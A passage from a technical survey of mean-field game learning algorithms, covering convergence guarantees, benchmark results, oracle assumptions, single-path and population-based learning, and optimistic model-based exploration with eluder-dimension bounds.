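where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The rate of change of D is the sum of two terms. One is J(π; μ^π*) − J(π*; μ^π*), which cannot be positive because π* is a best response to its own flow. The other is the sum from the uniqueness proof, which monotonicity makes negative unless the two population flows are the same.

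This proof gives no convergence rate and does not cover the discrete algorithm, where a finite step can overshoot. *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017) proves convergence for discrete steps that shrink like 1/n, but in a narrower class of continuous games, with monotone and convex costs and no noise in the agents' movement.

A weaker guarantee holds without monotonicity. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves that the average regret of online mirror descent falls like 1/τ, where τ is the learning time. Regret is the extra return that an agent could have earned by using the best single policy throughout while the population changed as it did. If a coordinator picked a past moment at random and told everyone to use the policy from that moment, an agent could gain almost nothing by committing to another policy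 in advance. This is a form of correlated equilibrium. The policies may keep changing forever, so online mirror descent is not a reliable way to find a Nash equilibrium without monotonicity.

Perolat and colleagues ran far larger experiments than earlier ones. One simulated 10,000 steps of the evacuation of a 20-storey building with 200 × 200 squares per floor. Counting each square at each step separately gives 8 billion states. Online mirror descent converged faster than fictitious play and needed half the memory, 0.21 terabytes rather than 0.42.

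The largest test had 273 billion states and more than a trillion state-action pairs. A crowd on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid followed a point of interest that jumped in a random direction every 200 steps. The number of states is one million positions times 200 steps times the 1,365 possible histories of up to five jumps. In these single-population tests, agents disliked crowds and the transitions did not depend on μ, so the tests show how far the method scales within the monotone class.

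Guo and Laurière compared several methods in a smaller monotone game, where a crowd moves towards the front of a concert room on a 15 × 15 grid. After 1,000 rounds, online mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had the lowest exploitability, about 0.0077 without movement noise and 0.00075 with it. The undamped best-response loop and its softmax version were still oscillating at high exploitability.

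### Last-iterate convergence and mirror-prox

Fictitious play's guarantee applies to an average of policies, which is awkward to store when each policy is a neural network. Under a last-iterate guarantee, the latest policy itself converges. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) cites such a result by Isobe, Abe and Ariu. In the method they analyze, each round solves a modified game that penalizes agents for departing from the previous policy, as measured by KL divergence, and the solution becomes the next policy. The drawback is that every round requires solving a whole game exactly.

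Mirror-prox instead uses two steps that each need little computation. It takes a trial step, measures the direction of improvement there, then returns to the starting point and moves in that direction. The benefit is clear in a game where one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary simultaneous steps spiral outwards, moving 12% further from the solution (0, 0) each round. With the trial step, the distance shrinks by about 10% each round.

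Bayraktar and colleagues apply this idea to games in continuous time. Their algorithm keeps a guess at the distribution of agents over states and actions at each time, and a multiplier that plays the role of the value function. Each update shifts agents towards actions that look better under the current multiplier, and adjusts the multiplier according to how badly the guessed distributions violate the flow equation. The algorithm never has to compute a best response or the value of the current policy.

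The guesses can violate the flow equation, so their average may not be a possible population flow. For finite-state games, the algorithm corrects the average by keeping its action probabilities in each state and recomputing the flow from the starting distribution. After K rounds, the exploitability of the corrected result is of order 1/√K, so reaching exploitability ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The theorem requires monotone costs that are Lipschitz in the population, finitely many actions, and an initial guess that gives every state and action positive probability, but it does not require a potential. The guarantee again applies to an average, not the last iterate.

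The proof requires fixed transitions for the same reason as the uniqueness proof. When Bayraktar and colleagues compare two candidate solutions, the terms from the flow equation cancel because both candidates obey the same equation, leaving only the monotonicity sum for the costs. If the transition probabilities depended on the population, the flow terms would not cancel.

### Tests outside the monotone class

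Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient method can solve every game that lacks such structure, but a method may still do well on many of them. Magnino and colleagues built *Bench-MFG* to test this for stationary equilibria. They classify games as non-interacting, contractive, monotone, potential or "dynamics-coupled", meaning that transitions depend on the population. They also include the herding game with two bars and cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors.

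The benchmark compares eight algorithms, all with exact knowledge of the model. Three respond optimally to a population: the plain best-response loop, its damped version and fictitious play. Three are forms of policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy and then switches to the actions that look best. The smoothed form averages populations, and the Boltzmann form uses softmax. The other two are online mirror descent and a particle swarm, which searches for low exploitability by moving 200 candidate policies.

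The most informative results are for randomly generated games with population-dependent transitions, where none of the monotone guarantees apply. The population either adds to the transition weights or multiplies them, and it affects the rewards in one of the same two ways. The table gives the mean exploitability over ten games of each kind.

| Algorithm | 5 states, additive transitions, multiplicative rewards | 5 states, both multiplicative | 25 states, both additive |
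|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response loop | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 |
| Damped loop | 1.45 | 0.040 | 0.0009 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.041 | 0.0030 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 | 0.322 | 0.0010 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 | 0.744 | 0.951 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.010 | 1.437 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 0.184 | 3.863 |

In the first column, every method except the particle swarm has a mean exploitability above 0.6. The standard deviations are large, about 3.3 for the plain loop, so a few games account for much of the failure. In the second column, the plain loop's standard deviation is three times its mean. With ten games, this implies that the loop nearly solved nine and failed on one, with an exploitability of about 0.73 on that game.

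The plain loop's success with 25 states is weak evidence that it would work for an epidemic or a traffic jam, where the effect of the crowd does not average out. In the 5-state and 25-state games, each transition weight contains a sum of independent random coefficients, weighted by the population shares. For an evenly spread population, the standard deviation of this sum is 0.45 with 5 states and 0.20 with 25, so the population probably has little influence in many of the larger games.

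Online mirror descent did badly in all three columns, even where the plain loop succeeded, so population-dependent transitions alone are unlikely to explain its failure. Boltzmann policy iteration, which also uses softmax, failed in the same 25-state games, which suggests a problem with temperatures or step sizes. Magnino and colleagues found online mirror descent very sensitive to these settings, although it often reached low exploitability in their hand-built games, especially the cyclic ones. Fictitious play has no settings to tune, and it converged in several games that its convergence theory does not cover.

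In one of the hand-built dynamics-coupled games, agents on a 5 × 5 grid try to reach a corner. A move is less likely to succeed when the target square is crowded, and it always fails once the square holds 18% of the population. At the computed equilibrium, every agent stands still. Trying to move incurs a small penalty whether or not the move succeeds, so an agent has no reason to try when its chance of success is too small.

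The particle swarm needs no assumptions about the game, but it performs poorly on large games. In random games with 400 states, multiplicative transitions and additive rewards, its exploitability was about 5.3 after 432 seconds. Fictitious play took 274 seconds and the plain loop took less than 182, and both kept exploitability below 0.001.

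## Planning oracles and what data a learner may request

All eight algorithms in *Bench-MFG* used exact formulas for the transitions and rewards. A learner without those formulas has to estimate the transitions and rewards from data, and convergence theorems make very different assumptions about what data it can request. Many assume a planning oracle, which returns samples for any population state the learner specifies, including states that no policy can produce.

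### Six kinds of access

From strongest to weakest, the learner may have:

1. A known model. The learner can calculate every transition probability and reward, and needs no data.
2. A simulator that accepts any state, action and population state (s, a, μ) and returns a reward and a random next state.
3. An oracle that accepts a policy and any population flow, and returns the trajectory of one agent following that policy in that flow. The learner can no longer place the agent in a state of its choice.
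4. Trajectory sampling. The learner chooses a policy π for the population and a policy π̃ for one agent, and sees that agent's trajectory. The flow is always μ^π.
5. One agent's single unbroken stream of experience, with no restarts.
6. Many agents that each learn from their own stream, with no coordinator.

A learner can use any of the first three kinds to imitate the next one on the list. A known model can generate the simulator's samples, and a chain of simulator calls produces a trajectory. A learner with an oracle for flows can imitate trajectory sampling by estimating μ_2 from many first steps at the known starting distribution, requesting second steps at that estimate, and continuing in this way to step H. The reverse is generally impossible, because no choice of π and π̃ yields data at a population state that the agents cannot reach.

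### Population states that no policy can produce

In the two-decision epidemic, if a fraction p of the healthy agents goes out at time 0, the infected share at time 1 is 0.20 + 0.16p, so it lies between 0.20 and 0.36 whatever the agents do. A planning oracle would also return samples for a share of 0.70, where a healthy agent that goes out has a 70% risk of infection. These samples are accurate but useless, because the infected share doesn't reach 0.70 in either the equilibrium or the social optimum.

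The oracle also hides the effort of reaching the population states that do matter. With an oracle, each sample at an infected share of 0.28 takes one request. In the real population, half of the healthy agents must first go out at time 0, which no single agent can bring about. Later population states require control over several steps. The highest possible infected share at time 2, about 0.59, occurs only if every healthy agent goes out twice. The learner also cannot list the reachable states in advance, because they depend on the transition probabilities it is trying to learn.

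Some algorithms may request unreachable flows during normal operation. In the room with two heavy doors, one possible flow sends everyone through the left door, and another sends everyone through the right. Their average has half the agents at each door and then all of them outside. No policy produces this flow, because only half the agents get through when they split evenly between the doors. An algorithm that averages flows, such as fictitious play, may still need a best response to it, and only an oracle can supply the data.

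### What published algorithms assume

Guo and colleagues state that for GMF-Q "it is assumed that one has access to a population simulator". Besides a next state and a reward, their simulator returns the entire next population distribution, which is more than the simulator in the list provides. Even with this extra information, the guarantee requires many updates. With the Q-learning step sizes from their experiment, the bound on the number of updates grows roughly like ε^−5.6, multiplied by a logarithm raised to a power above 20.

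In 2023, Huang and colleagues wrote that learners are usually assumed to have a planning oracle that can be queried at an "arbitrary (even unachievable) density", where density means population state. In their 2024 paper, they attributed this assumption to Guo's paper, the fictitious play of Perrin and colleagues, and the regularized Q-learning of Anahtarci, Karıksız and Saldi.

The convergence proof for fictitious play covers only transitions that do not depend on the population. In that setting, the average policy produces exactly the average flow, so a controller could have everyone follow the average policy while one agent learns a best response. This requires only trajectory sampling. The same method does not carry over to Perrin's test with population-dependent dynamics, where the average policy need not produce the average flow.

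In 2026, Akbaş and colleagues still made the strong assumption that a simulator is available for any state, action and population distribution. Their algorithm queries it for every state-action pair at every Q-learning update.

In this literature, "oracle" can also mean a computational oracle, which takes a known model and returns its equilibrium. It supplies no information about the real environment, but it saves the learner a calculation that may be very long. The two papers led by Jiawei Huang give the learner a set of candidate models, one of which is true. Even after the data have singled out a model, it still has to be solved. Sample complexity counts only trajectories, so an algorithm can need little data and still be impractical to run. The 2024 paper therefore adds a heuristic version that needs less computation.

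In a third sense, a mean-field oracle returns the population that results when everyone follows a given policy. An algorithm can work without one of these oracles and still need another.

### Two learning rates, two solutions

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, let one agent's history stand in for the population. If everyone follows the same policy and the population settles down, the share of time that one agent spends in each state approaches the share of agents there. The learner can therefore estimate μ from a single agent's visits. In its simplest form, the method makes two updates after each move from s to s':

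μ ← μ + ρ_μ ( δ_{s'} − μ )

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ρ_Q { r(s, a, μ) + γ max over a' of Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) }

Here δ_{s'} is the distribution with all its mass on s', and ρ_μ and ρ_Q are learning rates. If ρ_μ is much smaller than ρ_Q, the population estimate hardly moves while Q approaches the values of a best response. The estimate then moves slowly towards the population that this response produces, as in the best-response loop, and the target is the equilibrium. If ρ_μ is much larger than ρ_Q, the estimate changes almost as soon as the policy does, as in mean-field control, and the method is meant to find the social optimum.

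In the first experiment, agents moved along a line, and their costs depended on the population's average position. This problem has an exact solution for comparison. With 41 positions and 21 actions, the program ran 80,000 episodes of 2,000 steps each. It approximated the equilibrium when ρ_Q fell like n^−0.55 and ρ_μ like k^−0.85, where n counts visits to a state-action pair and k counts episodes. With exponents of −0.65 and −0.15, it approximated the social optimum. The control version was noisier because, at the end of the run, the latest observation still had a weight of 18% in the population estimate. In both versions the population affected only costs, so the experiment does not test population-dependent dynamics.

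On average, the two updates leave Q and μ unchanged only when Q is optimal against μ and μ is the population that Q's policy produces. These equilibrium conditions do not depend on the learning rates, so speed alone cannot explain the second result. The large weight on the latest observation may explain part of the difference, because it lets the agent's own moves visibly change the population that determines its costs.

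The 2020 theory avoids the problem by redefining Q for control. The value of action a in state s is calculated as if every agent in s also took a, so the population changes with the action. Because of this definition, the control algorithm in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) tracks a separate population estimate and trajectory for each state-action pair, which means 30 of each with 10 states and 3 actions. The game version needs only one of each.

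The 2020 paper also assumed that both updates, run at very different speeds, always settle at a single stable point. For games, this assumption replaces contraction. The paper gave no convergence rate. The 2023 paper proves convergence for finite games with smoothed policies, also without a rate, and its accuracy depends on the amount of smoothing. *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a quantitative result for any fixed ratio of the two learning rates, whereas the earlier proof needed the ratio to tend to zero or infinity. It assumes a uniform Doeblin condition, which requires enough randomness for agents to forget their starting states, whatever the actions and population.

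*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Infinite Horizon Mean Field Problems in Continuous Spaces* (2023) extends the idea to continuous spaces, with separate learning rates for the policy, the value function and the population. The population's rate is the largest when the target is the social optimum.

### Sandbox learning on a single path

Sandbox learning, which uz Zaman, Koppel and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path*, targets only the equilibrium but comes with an explicit rate. It follows one agent and never resets it. After each step, the learner

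1. updates Q from the latest transition,
2. updates its estimate P̂(s, s') of the probability of moving from s to s' under the current policy,
3. moves the population estimate a little towards the distribution that P̂ predicts for the next step,
4. moves the policy, by a larger amount, towards the softmax of Q, with some random exploration.

Changing the policy and the population at every step would normally make the estimates inaccurate, because old transitions come from a different process. The method therefore shrinks its step sizes quickly within each episode, so that the process hardly changes, and resets them to a larger value when the next episode begins. It needs about ε^−2 episodes of about ε^−2 steps each, or about ε^−4 steps in total, to come within ε of the smoothed equilibrium.

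The theorem requires the contraction condition d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1 from the GMF-Q analysis, applied to the softmax response. It also requires that some sequence of actions can take an agent from any state to any other, at every population state on a fine grid. An epidemic without recovery violates the second condition, because infected agents never become healthy. An epidemic with recovery violates it when the infected share is zero, because nobody can catch the disease, so the grid must exclude that point.

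In the experiment, agents on a 5 × 5 grid preferred four central squares but disliked crowds. The estimates converged within 300 episodes of 50,000 steps each, or 15 million steps in total. They also converged when the agents could leave three of the squares but never return, which violates the second condition. As in the two-rate experiment, the population affected rewards but not transitions.

"Oracle-free" here means that the method needs no mean-field oracle. At every step, the environment must still generate the agent's next state using the learner's own estimate of μ, even if the real population distribution is different. Two-time-scale Q-learning has the same requirement. Both methods therefore have less control over the agent than trajectory sampling allows, but more control over the population. If the estimated infected share in the epidemic were 0.70, the simulator would have to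 use that value to generate the next state. An individual living through a real epidemic could not collect data this way, because they cannot set the infected share.

### Learning inside a real population

Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, object to this control over the population. Their learner can change agents' policies but not their states. It observes N agents playing one uninterrupted game, and μ is whatever distribution their states form.

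The agents first keep their policies fixed while the learner estimates the action values q. It waits several steps between updates so that the population has time to settle. Then every agent changes its policy once. In each state s, the new action probabilities are the vector u that maximises

⟨u, q(s, ·)⟩ + h(u) − ‖u − π(s)‖² / (2η)

The first term favours actions with high estimated values. The second, h, is a regulariser such as entropy, and the third penalises large departures from the current policy π(s), with η as the step size. Unlike the best-response loop, the method never has to fully solve a decision process between policy changes.

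In the centralised version, the learner uses one agent's data and gives every agent the same new policy. After about ε^−2 time steps, the expected error is at most ε plus a term of order 1/√N. In the independent version, each agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards, and the agents agree in advance only on the number of rounds. Their policies drift apart because they learn from different random experiences, but the theory requires the policies to stay close to a common policy. Each agent must therefore spend longer estimating values, and the number of steps grows like ε^−(2+a), where a depends on the game and is zero if the game is smooth enough.

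| Method | Source of data | Steps for error ε | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-time-scale Q-learning | One agent, at the estimated μ | No rate in the 2020 and 2023 papers | One stable limit, smoothed policy |
| Sandbox learning | One agent, at the estimated μ | ε^−4 | Contraction, every state reachable from every other |
| Mirror ascent, centralised | N agents, at their actual μ | ε^−2, plus an error of order 1/√N | Contraction, stable population, mixing, strong regularization |
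| Mirror ascent, independent | N agents, at their actual μ | ε^−(2+a), plus an error of order 1/√N | As for the centralised version |

Yardim and colleagues report that the method of Anahtarci, Karıksız and Saldi needs on the order of ε^(−4|A|) samples to reach error ε, where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many samples. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps with sandbox learning and about four times as many with centralised mirror ascent.

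The last comparison counts time steps, not the total number of moves by all the agents. As uz Zaman and colleagues point out, bringing the 1/√N term down to ε takes about ε^−2 agents. Together they make about ε^−4 moves, the same order as in sandbox learning. Counting time steps is reasonable for a real population, where the agents all move at once, but the total number of moves matters more on a computer that simulates them one by one.

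The conditions of mirror ascent rule out many standard models. The population update under a fixed policy must be a contraction, which Yardim and colleagues guarantee by requiring

D_s + D_a + L_T < 1

where D_s is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of two states under the same action and population, and D_a is the same for two actions in one state. Crowd motion on a large grid fails the condition even with L_T = 0, because D_s is 1 for distant squares. The epidemic with an infection coefficient of 0.8 and a recovery probability of 0.3 gives 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.3. A sharper bound would not help, because when everyone socialises, that epidemic has two population states that reproduce themselves.

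The method also requires that every agent have some chance of being in any state after a fixed time, and that every action keep a minimum probability. The regularization must exceed a threshold that depends on the game, so the learned policy remains biased even with more data. Yardim and colleagues left open whether this bias could be removed by a regularizer that periodically recentres on the latest policy, like the updated prior of Cui and Koeppl.

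Akbaş and colleagues describe two newer methods that relax some of these requirements for long-run average rewards. Zeng and colleagues' method learns along a single path without regularization, under a structural condition that allows several equilibria. Ocello and colleagues' method keeps entropy regularization but replaces the full simulator with a weaker one that can reset an agent and move it forward.

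### Trajectory sampling and its controller

The 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues assumes only that the set of candidate models contains the true one and that transitions and rewards are Lipschitz in μ. It does not require contraction, monotonicity or mixing, but the learner needs a central controller that can give every agent a policy.

In trajectory sampling, the population's policy π determines which population states occur, and π̃ determines which actions the learner tests there. If all healthy agents in the epidemic keep their distance at time 0, their trajectories contain no data on going out at that time. Sending out a single agent in repeated runs reveals the 20% risk without changing the infected share. The learner needs such data to measure exploitability.

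The learner does not observe μ but can estimate it by setting π̃ = π and repeating the run. If all healthy agents go out, the estimate of the infected share at time 1 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 trajectories and about 1 point with 2,500.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues called trajectory sampling reasonable for games with central controllers that "can manipulate all the agents' policies". A warehouse operator can do this with its robots, and a programmer can do it with simulated agents. But a health authority cannot control when each person goes out, and a navigation service can at most direct its own users. For epidemics and road traffic, trajectory sampling is therefore mainly a model of learning in simulation.

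Even where such a controller exists, it could impose the social optimum, so the reason to seek an equilibrium instead is not obvious. The 2024 paper justifies this choice by appealing to centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the controller sets the policies only during training. The agents later act for themselves, so the final policy should be one that no agent gains by abandoning.

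In simulation, the kind of access that is realistic depends on how the program is designed. If μ is an input to the code, providing the strong oracle takes no extra work. If the program instead moves N agents, their positions determine μ, and the learner can choose μ only if the program can start the agents in any positions. Yardim and colleagues note that this may be impossible in strategic video games, and that forcing a large number of drivers into a particular configuration would be difficult and costly.

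The sample complexity counts each trajectory as a run of the whole population. A controller that records all N agents gets N trajectories from one run, so the count can overstate the number of runs required. But these trajectories all come from the same population flow, and the controller has to change everyone's policy and run the population again to see a different one.

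## Exploration when only some population states can be reached

Under trajectory sampling, each run reveals the dynamics only along the flow the chosen policy produces. To use samples efficiently, a learner must therefore choose policies that lead the population to informative states, without knowing in advance where any policy leads.

### Optimism in ordinary reinforcement learning

A single agent already faces a simpler form of this problem. Suppose it starts at one end of a row of 20 squares. One action moves it forward, the other ends the run, and the only reward lies beyond the last square. An agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability collects the reward about once in a million runs.

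The standard remedy is optimism under uncertainty. The learner keeps every model that its data have not ruled out and follows the policy with the highest return under any of these models. On the row of squares, this means treating every untried action as if it led to the reward. Each run then either succeeds or includes an action that the learner had never tried on the square where it takes it. There are 40 pairs of square and action, so the learner fails at most 40 times.

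The general argument is short. Let M* be the true model, π* its best policy, M̂ the most favourable plausible model and π̂ the best policy in M̂. If M* is among the plausible models, the return of π̂ in M̂ is at least as high as the best true return, so

J_{M*}(π*) − J_{M*}(π̂) ≤ J_{M̂}(π̂) − J_{M*}(π̂)

The left side is the loss from using π̂. The right side is the error in the predicted return of π̂, which the learner is about to run. So π̂ can be much worse than optimal only if M̂ predicts its return badly, and in that case running π̂ produces evidence against M̂. The regret is the total loss over all episodes. If it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

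### What a population changes

In a mean-field problem, the unknown transition function takes μ as an input as well as s and a. These inputs no longer form a finite list that the learner can work through, and one agent's actions cannot produce a new μ.

Suppose two models of the two-decision epidemic remain plausible. In model A, the infection risk from going out equals the infected share i. Model B is the same up to a share of 0.28, but above that the risk is 2i − 0.28. Unless more than half of the healthy agents go out at time 0, the share at time 1 does not exceed 0.28 and the models make the same predictions. If all healthy agents go out, model A predicts a 36% risk at time 1 and model B predicts 44%.

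Random actions by individual agents help little because they average out. If the current policy keeps everyone at home and 10% of healthy agents go out as an experiment, the infected share rises only to 0.216. The learner could repeat this forever without being able to tell the two models apart. To distinguish them, it has to change what most of the population does.

Optimism extends to this setting because the learner chooses a policy, not a population state. It computes the flow that each plausible model predicts for each policy, picks the most promising pair of policy and model, and runs that policy. If the real population follows a different flow, the learner can detect from the data that the model was wrong.

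### M3-UCRL

Pásztor, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm for mean-field control, M3-UCRL, and proved general regret bounds for it. Agents have continuous states, such as positions on a map, and move according to

s' = f(s, a, μ) + noise

The learner knows the rewards and observes μ, but does not know f. Each episode has four steps:

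1. Fit a statistical model to all the transitions so far. It returns a best estimate m(s, a, μ) and an uncertainty σ(s, a, μ).
2. Treat a function f̃ as plausible if it stays within βσ of m everywhere, where β sets the confidence level.
3. Among all policies and all plausible functions, find the pair (π, f̃) with the highest average return. The flow in this calculation is the one that f̃ predicts for π.
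4. Let every agent follow π for one episode, and add the representative agent's transitions to the data.

The search in step 3 is hard because it covers a set of functions. In practice, the program trains an auxiliary policy that picks a next state within the allowed range at each point. It can then optimise both policies together with gradient methods.

Pásztor and colleagues measure the distance between the predicted and the real population as the smallest average distance that agents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The main step of their proof shows that this distance is at most a constant times the uncertainty σ, averaged over the places that the real population visits. So if the real population ends up far from the prediction, it has passed through regions where the model was uncertain, and the new data reduce that uncertainty.

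After T episodes, the regret is at most of order

β_T L_r (1 + L_π) L̄^(H−1) √(H³ T I_T)

L_π bounds how fast policies can change with an agent's state and with μ. I_T measures how much uncertainty can remain over T episodes in the worst case, so it is small when a few observations are enough to determine the function. The bound does not depend on the number of agents. The bound for a comparable method by Sessa and colleagues, which treats N agents separately, has an extra factor of N^(H/2), which is 10^10 for 100 agents and 10 steps.

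The weak point is the factor L̄^(H−1), where

L̄ = 1 + 2(1 + L_π)(L_f + 2βL_σ)

Here L_f and L_σ are the Lipschitz constants of f and σ. Even in the best case for agents that simply move by their chosen step, where L_f = 1 and the other constants are zero, L̄ is 3. The factor over 21 steps is then about 3.5 billion. L̄ also contains β, which can grow with the number of episodes, so the average loss is guaranteed to vanish only if β grows very slowly.

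M3-UCRL did far better in the experiment than this bound suggests. Agents start in one corner of a square area with four rooms joined by narrow corridors, and have 21 steps to spread out evenly. After 30 episodes, M3-UCRL achieved a reward of 77.86, compared with 78.26 for a policy computed with known dynamics. It took roughly the first ten episodes to learn to get through the corridors. Tabular Q-learning did worse even after more than 10 million episodes, although it was run on a version with discrete states and actions, which also affects the comparison.

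However, crowding in this experiment affects only the reward. The movement rule, s + a plus noise with walls blocking movement, does not contain μ. The experiment therefore shows efficient exploration of a building but does not test exploration of population-dependent dynamics. The theory is also less complete when f depends on μ. For Gaussian process models, known results show that the uncertainty shrinks fast enough with common kernels on ordinary vectors, but Pásztor and colleagues left the case where inputs include distributions to future work.

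The noise assumption also excludes many models. It requires each next state to be one predicted point plus random noise that has the same distribution everywhere. A driver who turns left or right with equal probability does not fit, because the average of the two destinations may be a place where no driver goes. An epidemic model does not fit either, because an agent becomes infected or stays healthy, with no state in between.

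### Fitting models by maximum likelihood

The 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues removes the noise assumption by comparing whole probability distributions. The learner starts with a finite set of candidate models, one of which is true, and scores each by the probability it assigns to the observed transitions. It does not need to observe μ. One round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute every model's log-likelihood on all the data so far.
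2. Keep the models whose score is within log(2|M|KH/δ) of the best, where |M| is the number of candidates, K the number of rounds and δ the allowed probability of failure.
3. Use the remaining models to choose the next policy.
4. Run the policy and record transitions from every step.

The margin in step 2 is wide enough that bad luck is very unlikely to eliminate the true model. For example, with 1,000 candidates, 100 rounds, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the learner discards a model only when the data are over 40 million times less likely under it than under the best one.

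In step 4, the learner starts a new run for each h and keeps only the transition at step h. This makes the observations from different steps independent, but a round takes H runs.

For control, step 3 is the usual optimistic choice of the policy and model with the highest average return. The regret bound limits only the average loss over all rounds, so the last policy may not be good. The learner therefore picks a few policies from these rounds at random, tests them and returns the best. With δ = 0.05 and an allowed error of 0.1, it tests eight policies with about 9,200 runs each.

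### Why a game needs a second policy

An equilibrium does not maximise the average return, so optimism about that return does not lead to an equilibrium. The learner instead takes any remaining model M and computes an equilibrium π of that model. To test π, it then searches all remaining models M̃ and all deviations π̃ for the pair in which a lone agent gains most by abandoning π.

Write Δ_M(π̃, π) for this gain in model M. It cannot be positive in the model for which π is an equilibrium, so if the true model is still among the candidates,

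E_NE(π) ≤ Δ_M̃(π̃, π) ≤ Δ_M̃(π̃, π) − Δ_M(π̃, π)

The right side is the difference between two plausible models' predictions for the same deviation. If this difference is small, π is close to a true equilibrium. If it is large, at least one of the models must be wrong, and the learner can find out which by having one agent follow π̃ while everyone else follows π.

Trajectories of agents that follow π may never reveal the difference. Suppose two models of the epidemic differ only in the risk of going out at time 0, which is 20% in the first and 40% in the second. The population plans to keep its distance at time 0 and go out at time 1. Both models predict the same data for every agent that follows this plan. But a lone agent that goes out at time 0 reduces its cost by 0.09 in the first model and increases it by 0.27 in the second. The plan is an equilibrium only in the second model.

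A planner does not need to settle this question, because the plan is the social optimum in both models. One policy per round is therefore enough for control, while the algorithm for games collects a second set of trajectories and uses 2H runs per round. The game algorithm then returns the policy with the smallest value of Δ_M̃(π̃, π). It needs no further tests, because that value is an upper bound on the policy's exploitability.

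### Scoring a model without knowing the population

To compute a transition's likelihood, the learner needs the population state in which it occurred. It does not observe the true flow, so it scores each model at the flow that the model itself predicts:

ℓ(M) = Σ log P_{M,h}(s'_{h+1} | s_h, a_h, μ_{M,h}^π)

The sum runs over all observed transitions, and π is the policy that the population followed in each run.

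This allows errors to cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose everyone in the epidemic goes out at both times, so the infected share and the risk of infection at time 1 are both 0.36. A wrong model puts the risk at time 0 at 12.5% instead of 20%, so it predicts an infected share of only 0.30 at time 1. If it also sets the risk at time 1 to 1.2 times the share, it predicts the observed risk of 36%. Given the true share of 0.36, it would predict 43.2%.

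The data from time 0 show the mistake, because 20% of the healthy agents became infected rather than 12.5%. In general, the gap between a model's flow and the true flow is at most the sum of the model's earlier prediction errors, each measured at the flows the models themselves predict. So a model that fits the data at every step must also have nearly the right flow. Converting its errors to errors at the true population multiplies them by at most 1 + L_T H, which grows only linearly with the horizon.

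Predicting what a new policy will do is harder. Even if a model is accurate at the true population states, it has to work out the new flow by itself, and every error changes the population state it uses for the next step. If e_h is the average error of the transition probabilities at the true population state, the flow error satisfies

error_{h+1} ≤ (1 + L_T) error_h + e_h

In an outbreak without recovery that starts with 1% infected, where everyone goes out and the risk is 0.50 times the infected share, 41.1% are infected after ten steps. A model with a coefficient of 0.55 predicts 51.3%. The model's one-step errors at the true population states add up to 4.0 percentage points, but feedback through μ turns them into a gap of 10.2 points. The inequality above allows a gap of up to 19.3 points, which is less than twice the actual gap here, although other models may amplify errors far less.

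### How many surprises a set of models allows

The amount of data also depends on how often a new observation can reveal something that earlier ones did not settle. Huang and colleagues measure this by the model-based eluder dimension. Let x stand for a triple (s, a, μ), and let D(M₁, M₂)(x) be the distance between the next-state distributions that two models predict there. The distance is either total variation or the Hellinger distance, which works well with likelihoods. A point x is independent of earlier points x₁, …, x_n if some pair of candidate models satisfies

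D(M₁, M₂)(x₁)² + … + D(M₁, M₂)(x_n)² ≤ ε²

and D(M₁, M₂)(x) > αε

for a constant α ≥ 1. The two models almost agree on everything seen so far but still disagree at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of those before it, for some accuracy no finer than ε.

In the main example, transition probabilities are linear in d known features:

P(s' | s, a, μ) = φ(s, a, μ) · ψ(s')

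The learner knows φ but not ψ. The eluder dimension is then about d, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states, actions and population states. Each independent point must have a feature vector φ that points at least partly in a direction that earlier points have not covered well. The proof tracks the determinant of a matrix built from these vectors. Each independent point multiplies the determinant by at least 3/2, so it grows exponentially with the number of points n. But n bounded vectors in d dimensions can make it grow only like n^d, so the sequence of independent points must end.

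In the epidemic example, suppose the risk is a linear function of the infected share i, with features 1 and i. Accurate data at two different shares then determine the risk everywhere, including at 70%, which no policy can reach at time 1. If the risk can instead be any Lipschitz function of μ, data at one population state give only limited information about others. With 10 states, even a grid with a step of 1/20 has about ten million population states, and models can disagree at one while almost agreeing at most of the rest. In 2024, Huang and colleagues showed that the eluder dimension can be exponential in the number of states, and introduced a partial eluder dimension that gives a sharper bound for games.

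The approach also covers known models mixed in unknown proportions, and deterministic motion with Gaussian noise. The second case includes part of the M3-UCRL setting, but M3-UCRL also allows some kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

### The number of trajectories

If every remaining model has a total squared error of at most B on past data, its error on the next observation can exceed αε in at most (B/ε² + 1) × dim rounds, where dim is the eluder dimension. Optimism turns this limit on surprises into a limit on regret. With returns scaled to at most 1, the number of rounds needed for an error of ε is of order

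K ≈ H² (1 + L_r H)² (1 + L_T H)² × ( ((1 + L_T)^H − 1) / L_T )² × dim / ε²

apart from constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the number of candidate models. The factor with L_r accounts for the effect of flow errors on rewards, and 1 + L_T H for scoring each model at its own flow. The large bracket comes from the compounding of errors under a new policy. It adds up (1 + L_T)^(H−h) over all steps, and the table shows its square.

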